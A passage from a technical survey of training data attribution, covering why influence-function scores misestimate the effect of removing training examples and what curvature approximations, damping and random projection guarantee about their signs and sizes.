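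The rank correlations between scores and exact effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The scores usually had the right sign but understated the size of the effect, often by a lot. For the loss on a test example, however, the scores consistently understated only the effects that raised the loss.

Koh and colleagues also scored naturally occurring groups, such as all the examples one crowdworker wrote for a language dataset. For these groups, the scores' rank correlation with retraining was 0.77 to 0.86. They describe the most prolific worker, who wrote 35,000 examples, as having a negative influence on test performance and say that the examples lowered performance on many genres of text, but they also report that removing the examples made overall performance worse. At least one of these statements seems to have its sign reversed.

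### Why the scores are too small

A group of training examples contributes to both the gradient of the loss and the curvature that limits how far the parameters move. When the group is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, and the curvature decreases. Influence functions account only for the change in the gradient.

Suppose a model has one parameter and its training loss has a total curvature of 10, and a group of training examples contributes 4 of that curvature and a gradient of 3. Influence functions divide the gradient by the original curvature, so they predict that removing the group will move the parameter by 0.3. Retraining without the group reduces the curvature to 6, so the parameter actually moves by 0.5.

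Dividing by the remaining curvature amounts to one step of Newton's method, a standard procedure for finding a minimum. With many parameters, let H be the curvature matrix of the total training loss, including the regularisation. Let C be the part of H that comes from the removed group, and g the sum of the group's gradients. For a quantity f that depends linearly on the parameters, such as the weighted sum that logistic regression computes for a test example, the two predictions for removing the group are

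influence = ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ g

Newton approximation = ∇fᵀ (H − C)⁻¹ g.

Because H describes the total loss and not the average, the factor 1/n drops out. Koh and colleagues write the difference between the two predictions as

Newton approximation − influence = ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ᐟ² D(w) H⁻¹ᐟ² g,

where w lists the removed examples and D(w) is the error matrix

D(w) = (I − H⁻¹ᐟ² C H⁻¹ᐟ²)⁻¹ − I.

Multiplying C by H⁻¹ᐟ² on both sides rescales the parameters so that the total curvature is 1 in every direction. Along each eigenvector of the rescaled matrix, the group supplies a share s of the curvature, and D(w) equals 1/(1 − s) − 1. The Newton approximation therefore multiplies the influence along that eigenvector by 1/(1 − s). In the example with one parameter, s is 0.4 and the factor is 1.67. The factor is 2 for a group that supplies half of the curvature and 10 for one that supplies 90%.

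The Newton approximation uses the curvature at the old parameters, so it is exact only if the loss is quadratic. But it matched retraining closely on most datasets, with larger errors on the hospital data. Most of the error in the influence scores therefore came from leaving out the term with D(w).

### When the sign is safe

If the group consists of identical copies of one example x, its pull and its curvature lie along the same direction. The vector g is then a multiple of x, and C equals c·xxᵀ, where the number c grows with the number of copies. Multiplying out gives

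(H − c·xxᵀ) H⁻¹x = (1 − c·xᵀH⁻¹x) x,

from which it follows that

Newton approximation = influence / (1 − c·xᵀH⁻¹x).

The quantity c·xᵀH⁻¹x is again the share s. It is always below 1 because the regularisation still supplies some curvature after the copies are removed. Removing copies of one example therefore only rescales the score, so its sign is right for every test example, as far as the Newton approximation holds.

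Influence scores can still put two such groups in the wrong order. Suppose one group has an influence score of 1 and supplies 20% of the curvature in its direction, while another has a score of 0.8 and supplies 75%. Their Newton approximations are 1.25 and 3.2, so the group with the lower score has the larger effect. Koh and colleagues built a dataset of repeated points in which scores and Newton approximations correlate poorly for this reason.

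A group of different examples can pull in several directions and supply a different share of the curvature in each. If a group supplies 80% of the curvature along one axis and 20% along another, the factors are 5 and 1.25, and the result depends on how the influence divides between the two axes.

| Influence along the 80% axis | Influence along the 20% axis | Total influence | Newton approximation |
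|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +6.25 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +3.75 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | +2.50 |
| +1 | −5 | −4 | −1.25 |

A group can thus have an influence score of zero but a large actual effect, or a score with the wrong sign. In the last row the sign is right but the score is more than three times too large, so scores don't always underestimate the effect.

Koh and colleagues produced sign reversals of this kind with 120 synthetic training points in 60 dimensions. They picked the pairs of points for which influence scores and the Newton approximation predicted the most different directions of movement, then solved for a test example on which the two methods' predictions were almost uncorrelated. Because they searched for failures and didn't compare the scores with actual retraining, the example shows that reversals are possible but not that they are common. Why the scores did so much better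 on real datasets remained an open question.

### Bounds on the underestimate

In some cases the Newton approximation must lie between the influence and a fixed multiple of it. Koh and colleagues call this a cone constraint, because on a graph of effects against scores it confines every point to a cone. Let λ be the strength of the regularisation and σ the largest curvature of the training loss without it. For copies of one example, the multiple is

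1 + σ/λ.

For the total loss on the removed examples themselves, which matters in cross-validation, it is

1 + 3σ/(2λ) + σ²/(2λ²),

apart from a term that depends on third derivatives. The bounds are tight only when the regularisation is strong.

| λ ÷ σ | Largest multiple, copies of one example | Largest multiple, loss on the removed examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 66 |
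| 0.01 | 101 | 5,151 |

The ratio was small in the experiments, so the theory allowed very large errors, yet the points followed a narrow curve inside the cone. Stronger regularisation raised the correlations, which is consistent with the bounds. Damping adds the same kind of term to the curvature matrix but doesn't have the same benefit, because it changes only the score. Regularisation is part of the training objective, so it also limits how far the parameters move in retraining.

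Where the cone constraint holds, an influence score is a lower bound on the effect of removing a group. When a group is added, the score overestimates the effect. Adding the group in the one-parameter example, instead of removing it, raises the curvature from 10 to 14. The predicted movement is still 0.3, but the parameter moves by only 0.21. Koh and colleagues suggest that this overestimate could help researchers assess how vulnerable a model is to poisoned data.

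### The exception for test loss

The loss on a test example isn't a linear function of the parameters, and its curvature adds another error. For a convex loss, the second-order term is never negative, so it makes increases in loss larger than a linear estimate and decreases smaller.

Suppose a logistic regression model gives the correct class of a test example a probability of 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. Removing one group of training examples lowers the model's raw score for that class by 2, and removing another raises it by 2. Even if influence functions predict these score changes exactly, they use a linear approximation of the loss, so they predict loss changes of +1.00 and −1.00. The actual changes are +1.43 and −0.57. The second prediction implies a loss of −0.31, which is impossible because the loss can't fall below zero.

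The curvature of the loss can't reverse a sign by itself in this setting, because the loss always falls as the raw score for the correct class rises. It also doesn't affect the ranking of groups for a single test example. A researcher can avoid the error in size by using influence functions only to predict the new parameters and then calculating the loss at those parameters, although this takes more computation when there are many groups.

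### Many parameters and few removed examples

Influence scores can also underestimate the effect of removing a single example. In a model with many parameters, one example may supply much of the curvature in its own direction, because few others resemble it. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) report that scores tend to underestimate the effect of removals when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, even in logistic regression. Their rescaled scores take little extra computation and predicted the effects of removals much better on real datasets. They also describe data-poisoning attacks that rescaled influence functions would detect but ordinary ones would miss.

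Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derive how the errors grow in logistic regression with normally distributed features. Earlier guarantees required the loss to curve upwards strongly everywhere, which often isn't true in practice. Their theorem requires this only near the Newton step. For a random group of k examples out of n, with d features, they find that

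average error of the Newton approximation ≈ kd/n²

average gap between influence and Newton ≈ (k + d)√(kd)/n²,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. By a similar scaling argument, removing the group moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n in total. Dividing by this gives a relative error of roughly (k + d)/n for influence functions and √(kd)/n for the Newton approximation.

The number of features therefore limits the accuracy of influence functions even when k is 1. With a million training examples and 100 features, the relative error for removing one example is about 1 in 10,000 for influence functions and 1 in 100,000 for the Newton approximation. The proof covers only cases where k and d are much smaller than √n, but Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for larger random groups. The Newton approximation is rarely practical at scale because it needs a new matrix inverse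 for each group, while influence functions reuse the same one.

### The local response of a neural network

The training loss of a neural network usually has many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one. The effect of retraining without an example can therefore differ from the example's influence score even when the score is calculated without error. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* separates the reasons for this difference by starting from ordinary retraining without the example and changing the procedure in five steps until it matches the calculation of the score.

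| Change to the procedure | Name of the resulting difference |
|---|---|
| Start from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones | Warm-start gap |
| Penalise movement away from the trained parameters, as damping does | Proximity gap |
| Penalise changes to the model's outputs instead of training on the original labels | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearise the response | Linearisation error |
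| Approximate the matrix inversion | Solver error |

The proximal Bregman response is the result after the third change. If θₛ stands for the trained parameters, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where λ is now the damping. The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far the output on training example i has moved from its old value. For a squared-error loss, it is proportional to the squared difference between the new output and the old one.

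A partly trained model would keep changing if training continued, whether or not z was in the dataset, so retraining mixes this change with the effect of removing z. The proximal Bregman response avoids this by penalising changes in output. The old parameters already minimise everything except the term for z, so any change in them comes from removing z.

The researchers measured each difference by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data. The three gaps were larger than the two errors in every type of neural network they tested, and for most networks the errors were at least ten times smaller. In a small language model trained for ten passes through its data, the non-convergence gap was the largest. In logistic regression, all five differences were small.

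They also compared the influence scores with the change in test loss under three procedures, using networks trained on images of handwritten digits.

| Procedure | Correlation | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Retraining from scratch | Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
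| Retraining from the trained parameters | Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Retraining from the trained parameters | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| Proximal Bregman response | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Proximal Bregman response | Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The researchers removed only 20 examples, one at a time, for each network. With 20 pairs of values, correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction are common by chance, so the correlations with retraining from scratch are mostly consistent with no relationship. The perceptron's −0.55 probably reflects one or two extreme values, since its rank correlation is almost zero. The correlations with the proximal Bregman response are too high to be due to chance.

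The score therefore predicts what would happen if developers adjusted the finished model to stop fitting z while keeping its other outputs close to their old values. The researchers argue that this is enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples. The score is weaker evidence that the model would have behaved differently if z had never been in its training data. It predicts even the local response less well for larger groups of examples, because the linearisation error rises sharply as more are removed.

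### Effects smaller than training noise

A comparison with retraining can also fail because the exact effect is noisy. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat the leave-one-out effect as a random variable. They trained image classifiers on small datasets, with and without each training example, and measured the change in loss on every test example. One dataset had 150 training images and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, giving 135,000 training-test pairs. The other had 500 training images and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, giving 250,000 pairs.

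For each version of the training data, the researchers trained the model ten times, varying either the random starting parameters or the order of the examples, and kept the last five saved models from each run. For each pair, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero. A high p-value means the effect is hard to distinguish from noise.

| Data | Network | What varied | Mean p-value, exact effects | Mean p-value, influence scores |
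|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Two-layer | Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| Digits | Two-layer | Order of examples | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| Digits | Three-layer | Order of examples | 0.370 | 0.464 |
| Digits | Vision transformer | Order of examples | 0.786 | 0.369 |
| Photographs | Two-layer | Starting parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 |
| Photographs | Two-layer | Order of examples | 0.487 | 0.484 |

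In most settings, the noise hid the effect of a typical example. Nguyen and colleagues found low-noise pairs in most of their experiments, but these pairs were rare. They were more common when the dataset was small and every training run started from the same parameters. With the two-layer network on digits, almost every training image had a consistent effect across different data orders.

The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as exact probabilities. If an example has no effect, a well-calibrated test gives p-values that average about 0.5, but some of the averages here are much higher. This may be because the test compares every model trained with the example to every model trained without it. If both groups start from the same ten sets of parameters, the test counts differences between starting points as noise, even though they cancel in the average effect.

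Two researchers can retrain correctly and find opposite signs when noise is larger than the effect of removing an example. Suppose that removing an example raises a loss by 0.01 on average, but the change has a standard deviation of 0.05 across pairs of trainings. The loss falls in 42% of pairs, and a researcher would need about 100 pairs to place the average two standard errors above zero. An influence score that disagrees with a single retraining may therefore be right about the average.

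Nguyen and colleagues also compared average scores with average exact effects, using the two-layer network on digits and varying the starting parameters. They found no correlation for any method they tested. The signs in their formulas are somewhat confusing, because they define the exact effect as the change in loss after removing an example but give the influence function the sign for adding weight to it. Reversing that sign would not create a correlation.

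The spread of the scores across models was more useful because, for most of the methods, including influence functions, pairs whose scores varied little also tended to have stable exact effects. A researcher can therefore look for pairs with a reliable effect by calculating scores on several trained models, although a small spread doesn't show that the scores have the right sign.

### Predicting a distribution of models

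In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) respond that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They argue that a score should predict how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce, not the result of one retraining.

This view also covers effects that don't show up in an average. In a small regression task, removing one training point changed the average prediction for a test input more than removing any other. Removing a second point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs. A score for the average effect would rank this second point low.

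Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a new justification for the influence formula. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows how a small change in an example's weight affects the parameters at every step of training. Suppose that each step has size η, and that a parameter has a constant curvature h and feels a constant pull g from the example. The response starts at zero. Each step multiplies it by 1 − ηh and adds ηg, so after t steps it equals

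(g/h) × [1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ].

As training continues, this approaches the influence formula, g/h. With a pull of 1 and steps of 0.1, a direction with curvature 10 reaches its final response of 0.1 in one step. A direction with curvature 0.01 has a final response of 100, but reaches only 9.5 after 100 steps and 63 after 1,000. Damping of 0.1 also reduced the response in that direction to about 9, so a damped score can resemble the result of a short training run.

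The classical derivation requires the loss to have a single minimum. The general theorem instead assumes, among other conditions, that the step size shrinks over time and that training converges to a local minimum. The response may not match the formula in directions where the loss is completely flat, but this part of the response was negligible in the researchers' regression test. In that test, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training. The theorem is less informative about large language models, because their developers usually stop training well before convergence.

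The formula also moves each trained model only a short distance from its own minimum, so it can't represent a change in how often training reaches each minimum. Suppose half of all training runs end at a minimum where f is 0 and half at one where f is 1. Removing an example raises f by 0.001 at both minima but reduces the share of runs that reach the second from 50% to 49%. The influence score predicts an average rise of 0.001, but the actual average falls by 0.009.

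### Fixing the randomness

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) remove the noise from retraining by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the examples and every other random choice. Retraining the model with zero weight on some examples then has only one possible result, so an influence score can in principle match it exactly.

MAGIC computes the derivative of f with respect to every example's weight through the actual training run. It starts with the gradient of f at the final parameters and works backwards through the training steps. At each step, it calculates how the weight of each example in that batch affected f through that update, then adds up each example's contributions. It avoids all three gaps and the solver error because it works without a curvature matrix, damping or the assumption that training has converged. The only remaining source of error is the extrapolation from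 a small change in weight to complete removal.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method for predicting influence by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining the model. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

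The predicted sizes were also close to correct on the plotted test examples, whereas the earlier methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. This is stronger evidence than the rank correlation, which can't detect a constant added to every score. A 1% subset of CIFAR-10 contains 500 images, so an error of 0.001 in the same direction in every score would shift each predicted loss by 0.5. But errors that differ between images could cancel when the scores are summed, so the test doesn't establish the sign for each image.

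The predictions become less accurate as the removed share approaches 20%, because the response to the weights is nonlinear. The method also requires a smooth training procedure, in which a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the gradient. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to modify them so that their derivatives predict a model's behaviour. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training the model for a few hundred steps first was often enough to make the rest of training smooth, but the scores then omit the effect of the data used in those steps.

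MAGIC shows that the poor results in neural networks don't mean their response to training data is inherently unpredictable. With the randomness fixed, each example has a definite effect on one model, but that effect may have the opposite sign in a model that started from different parameters. To estimate the average effect, a researcher would have to repeat the calculation for several training runs and average the results.

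For each quantity f, the method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, it was faster than the earlier methods for a single test example, but its running time grows with each additional one. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that one backward pass through training can measure the effect on any weighted combination of test examples. A researcher who wants only the average effect on a hundred harmful replies can therefore compute it in one pass.

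Chen and colleagues estimate separate scores for many test examples by measuring a small number of combinations. Their two methods, MAGE and SPELL, use different combinations because the best ones for recovering the sizes of the scores aren't the best ones for a high LDS. MAGE is designed to recover the sizes, so it concentrates on test examples with large scores. SPELL is designed for a high LDS and gives all test examples equal importance. Each did better than the alternatives at its own goal, on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

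These estimates make a test example's scores too small overall, because each list of estimated scores is a projection of the true list onto the measured combinations, and a projection is never longer than the original. Under Chen and colleagues' approximation, the ratio of the estimated list's length to the true list's length equals the correlation between predicted and actual effects. If the correlation is 0.6, the estimated list is 60% as long as the true one, and the error is 80% as long as the true one.

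## Simplified curvature and what matrix perturbation theory guarantees

Because MAGIC takes so much computation for each behaviour, researchers who want to explain many behaviours of a large model use influence functions and replace the curvature matrix with one they can invert. The replacement can reverse the sign of a score even if every gradient is exact.

Let g be the gradient of the behaviour f, h the gradient of the loss on a training example, and F the positive definite curvature matrix that a researcher would ideally invert. The true score is gᵀF⁻¹h, which is the influence formula without its minus sign. It is proportional to the predicted effect of removing the example, though actually retraining without the example can give a different result. Replacing F with a simplified matrix B gives the approximate score gᵀB⁻¹h.

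### Cheaper curvature matrices

The simplest replacement is the identity matrix, which has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The score is then the ordinary dot product gᵀh, known as gradient similarity, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate any curvature.

Kronecker-factored curvature, or K-FAC, simplifies each layer's block of the curvature matrix using the two factors of the layer's gradient. For one token, the gradient of a linear layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these factors to compute dot products of gradients exactly, without building the full gradients. K-FAC treats the inputs and output gradients as statistically independent, so the block becomes the Kronecker product A ⊗ D, where A contains the average products of pairs of input coordinates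 and D the average products of pairs of output-gradient coordinates.

A layer of GPT-2 Small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its block has 5.6 trillion entries. A and D together have only 10 million, and inverting them separately is enough to invert the block.

The independence assumption can misstate the curvature. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and its input and output gradient are both 2 for half of the training examples and both 0 for the other half. The weight's average squared gradient, which serves as the curvature, is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient, which gives 2 × 2 = 4, so the score is twice as large as it should be. EK-FAC, a corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives 8. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues,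 2025) points out that EK-FAC can't correct the directions themselves.

Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix P with far fewer rows than the model has parameters. If P has m rows, the gradient becomes a list of m numbers, and the matrix to invert, PFPᵀ, is only m by m. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that larger projections predicted the results of retraining better in tests on GPT-2 Small, but larger projections also take more storage and memory. To reduce both, they compressed the projected gradients further and kept the estimated curvature only in the directions where it was largest, using the damping alone in all others. This let them score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model.

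Damping replaces F with F + λI, and heavier damping uses a larger λ. As λ grows, the curvature becomes nearly equal in all directions, and the score approaches gradient similarity divided by λ.

A researcher can also add damping unintentionally by stopping an iterative solver early. These solvers approximate the product of F⁻¹ and a gradient by making many small corrections. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J steps of size α has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping.

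### A sign that depends on a flat direction

Suppose that a model has two parameters, with

F = diag(1, 0.01), g = (1, 0.1), h = (1, −0.2).

The curvature is 1 along the first parameter and 0.01 along the second. The true score is 1 × 1/1 + 0.1 × (−0.2)/0.01 = 1 − 2 = −1. The second parameter determines the sign, even though both gradients are small along it, because dividing by its low curvature multiplies their product by 100.

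| Curvature matrix | Score |
|---|---|
| F | −1 |
| F with damping of 0.001 | −0.82 |
| F with damping of 0.005 | −0.34 |
| F with damping of 0.02 | +0.31 |
| F with damping of 0.1 | +0.73 |
| Identity (gradient similarity) | +0.98 |

The sign flips when the damping rises just above 0.0102, which is slightly more than the smaller curvature but only about 1% of the larger one.

An iterative solver with a step size of 0.5 has nearly converged in the steep direction after ten steps, but its score is still +0.90. The score doesn't turn negative until step 139.

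Projecting to a single dimension also gives the wrong sign. If P has one row whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, the score is +0.87 or +1.07. With two such rows, the score is exactly −1 half the time, when neither row is a multiple of the other.

### When the sign is guaranteed

Matrix perturbation theory studies how a change in a matrix affects its inverse, its eigenvalues and other quantities derived from it. To apply it here, we need to compare B with F in every direction. In the positive-semidefinite order, X ⪯ Y means that xᵀXx ≤ xᵀYx for every vector x. Suppose that, for some e between 0 and 1,

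(1 − e)F ⪯ B ⪯ (1 + e)F.

If e is 0.1, for example, B's curvature is within 10% of the true curvature in every direction, however flat.

Now rescale the parameters so that the true curvature is 1 in every direction. The gradients become u = F⁻¹ᐟ²g and v = F⁻¹ᐟ²h, the true score becomes uᵀv, and B becomes R = F⁻¹ᐟ²BF⁻¹ᐟ². The eigenvalues of R lie between 1 − e and 1 + e, so those of R⁻¹ lie between 1/(1 + e) and 1/(1 − e) and differ from 1 by at most e/(1 − e). Since the approximate score is uᵀR⁻¹v, its error is uᵀ(R⁻¹ − I)v, and therefore

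|approximate score − true score| ≤ e/(1 − e) × √(gᵀF⁻¹g) × √(hᵀF⁻¹h).

The two square roots are the lengths of u and v. They measure the original gradients in the inverse-curvature metric, in which a gradient is longer if it points along flat directions. Dividing the true score by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients in this metric. An error smaller than the true score can't reverse its sign, so the sign is right whenever

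|cosine| > e/(1 − e).

In the example, the lengths are √2 and √5, so the cosine is −1/√10, or −0.316. Any B with e below about 0.24 therefore gives the right sign.

Estimating a score's magnitude requires a larger cosine than getting its sign right. For the error to be at most a share r of the true score, the cosine must be at least 1/r times e/(1 − e). Estimating the score to within 10% therefore requires a cosine ten times as large as getting the sign right does.

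| e | Cosine needed for the sign | For a size within 50% | For a size within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | impossible |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | impossible |

"Impossible" means that the required cosine exceeds 1, so the bound can't guarantee that accuracy for any pair of gradients.

The same reasoning applies to how the scores rank training examples. If two examples have gradients h₁ and h₂, the difference between their scores is gᵀF⁻¹(h₁ − h₂), which is itself a score. The approximation therefore ranks the two examples correctly if the cosine between g and h₁ − h₂ is large enough.

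Self-influence is the score of an example for its own loss, gᵀF⁻¹g. It is always positive because F is positive definite. Any positive definite replacement, including the identity, also gives a positive score, so a correct sign is no evidence that B is accurate. The cosine is 1, so if e is 0.05, the self-influence is within about 5% of its true value.

### A weaker condition for the sign

Multiplying B by a positive constant changes the size of every score but no signs, so the sign depends only on how unevenly B distorts the curvature. Suppose that B's curvature is between c and C times the true curvature in every direction, and let

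k = (C − c)/(C + c).

The eigenvalues of R⁻¹ lie between 1/C and 1/c, and they differ from the midpoint of this range by at most a fraction k of the midpoint. The approximate score therefore equals the midpoint times the sum of uᵀv and an error of magnitude at most k‖u‖‖v‖, so its sign is right whenever the absolute cosine exceeds k. If c = 1 − e and C = 1 + e, then k = e, so the sign in the example is right for any e below 0.316.

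Damping of λ multiplies the example's two curvatures by 1 + λ and 1 + 100λ. This version of the condition guarantees the right sign for λ up to 0.0094, close to the value of 0.0102 at which the sign flips.

The condition also holds when the cosine is measured in B's metric instead of F's, because exchanging the two matrices leaves k unchanged, so a researcher can compute the cosine from the approximate matrix. Finding k is harder. If B doubles the curvature in some directions and halves it in others, k is 0.6. When B is the identity, C/c is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. That ratio is 100 in the example, so k is 0.98. Large networks have far more uneven curvature, so gradient similarity has almost no guarantee in them.

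We can calculate e for one of the simplifications, truncation. When Li and colleagues discard a direction with curvature σ, they replace the damped matrix's value of σ + λ with λ. If σ is the largest discarded curvature, e is σ/(σ + λ), so discarding only curvatures below a ninth of the damping λ keeps e below 0.1. This follows from the bound above and covers only the truncation, not the compression of the gradients or the choice of damping.

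### Additive errors and Weyl's inequality

Suppose we know only that the eigenvalues of B − F lie between −η and η. If we sort the eigenvalues of each matrix from largest to smallest, Weyl's inequality guarantees that each eigenvalue of B is within η of the corresponding eigenvalue of F. The largest eigenvalue of F is the maximum of xᵀFx over all vectors x of length 1. Replacing F with B changes xᵀFx by at most η for each x, so the maximum also changes by at most η. A similar argument covers the other eigenvalues.

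The inverse depends on relative changes, however. If η is 0.009, a curvature of 10 hardly changes, but one of 0.01 can fall to 0.001, which raises its inverse from 100 to 1,000. Let α be the smallest eigenvalue of F, and suppose that η is smaller than α. By Weyl's inequality, the smallest eigenvalue of B is at least α − η. Since B⁻¹ − F⁻¹ = B⁻¹(F − B)F⁻¹,

|approximate score − true score| ≤ η‖g‖‖h‖ / [α(α − η)].

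This bound uses the ordinary lengths of the gradients and divides by roughly the square of the smallest curvature. In the two-parameter example with η = 0.002, it allows an error of 25.6, which is useless for a true score of −1. But the same η ensures that B differs from F by at most a fraction η/α in every direction, so e is 0.2. The relative bound then limits the error to 0.79, which is small enough to guarantee the sign.

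Damping makes the additive bound more useful because the smallest eigenvalue of F + λI is at least λ. But the bound then applies to the damped score, which may already have a different sign from the true one.

Weyl's inequality also bounds only the change in eigenvalues, not in eigenvectors. The matrices diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1) have the same eigenvalues, but the second gives the example a score of +99.98 instead of −1. Correcting the eigenvalues, as EK-FAC does, therefore doesn't guarantee a correct score if the eigenvectors are wrong.

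### What random projection preserves

Researchers usually justify random projection by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It states that for n vectors of any dimension, a number of random dimensions proportional to log(n)/ε² is enough to preserve every pairwise distance to within a relative error of ε. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't justify projected influence scores, because projection also changes the matrix to be inverted. In the two-parameter example, the flat direction contributes only −0.02 to the ordinary dot product but −2 to the true score. A method that preserves dot products to within a few percent can therefore lose the term that determines the sign.

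The first result concerns scores without damping. Here F may be singular, and F⁻¹ then stands for the pseudoinverse, which ignores directions with zero curvature. The rank of F is the number of independent directions that remain. For gradients within those directions, projection preserves every score exactly if P never maps two different gradients to the same point, which requires at least as many rows as the rank. Otherwise, P maps some nonzero gradient to zero. That gradient's self-influence is positive before projection and zero afterwards, so no bound on the relative error can hold for all gradients. In models with many parameters, the rank is usually close to the number of training examples, so a million examples would require about a million rows.

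Damping removes this barrier by making very flat directions matter less. The required number of rows then depends on the effective dimension,

d(λ) = Σⱼ σⱼ/(σⱼ + λ),

where σⱼ are the eigenvalues of F. A direction much steeper than the damping counts as almost 1, and a much flatter one as almost 0. For example, suppose that F has 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 of 0.0001. Its rank is 10,010, but with damping of 0.1 its effective dimension is only about 19.

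Hu and colleagues prove that if m is at least a constant times [d(λ) + log(1/δ)]/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|projected score − damped score| ≤ ε × √(gᵀF⁻¹g) × √(hᵀF⁻¹h)

for all g and h in the range of F, meaning that neither has a component along directions with zero curvature. They also show that for some matrices, Gaussian projections need this many rows. The proof uses the same steps as the bound on B: it sandwiches one matrix between multiples of another and then inverts. But projection changes the gradients as well as the matrix, so the earlier bound doesn't apply directly. Both scores on the left include damping, while the lengths on the right don't, so these lengths can be very large for gradients along flat directions.

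The theorem limits the size of the error, but we can deduce a condition for the sign from it. The projected score has the same sign as the damped score if

|gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹h| > ε × √(gᵀF⁻¹g) × √(hᵀF⁻¹h).

In the two-parameter example, the product on the right is 3.16ε. With damping of 0.005, the damped score is −0.34, so any ε below about 0.107 keeps the sign negative. With damping of 0.1, the damped score is +0.73, which has the wrong sign, and a projection accurate enough to bring ε below 0.23 would preserve that error.

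Many researchers project each layer's inputs and output gradients separately because this takes less computation. Hu and colleagues extend their theorem to such projections for K-FAC, but not for EK-FAC. Each of the two projections must be accurate, so the total size needed grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many numbers per gradient, rather than four times as many.

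### Queries unlike the training data

When F is the average of hhᵀ over the training gradients h, every training gradient lies in the range of F, but a new query's gradient may have a component orthogonal to all of them. Although this component contributes nothing to the exact score, projection can mix it with the rest of the query's gradient, which Hu and colleagues call leakage.

Suppose F = diag(1, 0), the training gradient is (1, 0) and the query's gradient is (0.1, 3). The exact score is 0.1. Projections with the single row (1, 1) or (1, −1) both meet the rank condition, but they give scores of 3.1 and −2.9 respectively. Leakage can therefore reverse the sign even when the projection preserves all scores between training gradients exactly.

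With damping, Hu and colleagues bound the leakage by

ε × ‖g⊥‖ × ‖h‖ × (1/λ + 2‖F‖/λ²),

where g⊥ is the part of the query's gradient outside the range of F, and ‖F‖ is the largest eigenvalue. The lengths are ordinary ones. If ‖F‖ is 1 and λ is 0.1, the last factor is 210, so the guarantee is weak unless ε or g⊥ is tiny. The number of rows in this theorem also depends on the full rank again, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of queries. To be sure of the sign for a new query, the damped score must exceed the sum of the leakage bound and the earlier error bound.

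In Hu and colleagues' experiments on three image classifiers, each with 5,000 training examples, the errors on unseen test images began to fall once m was about as large as the effective dimension. The worst-case leakage bound may therefore be pessimistic. Agreement with retraining was nearly the best possible when m was roughly 10 to 100 times the effective dimension. Heavier damping made the projected scores closer to the damped ones, but the damping that best predicted retraining was usually moderate. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing the damping, using a large projection and a small validation set, and then choosing the projection size.

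### How much better curvature helps

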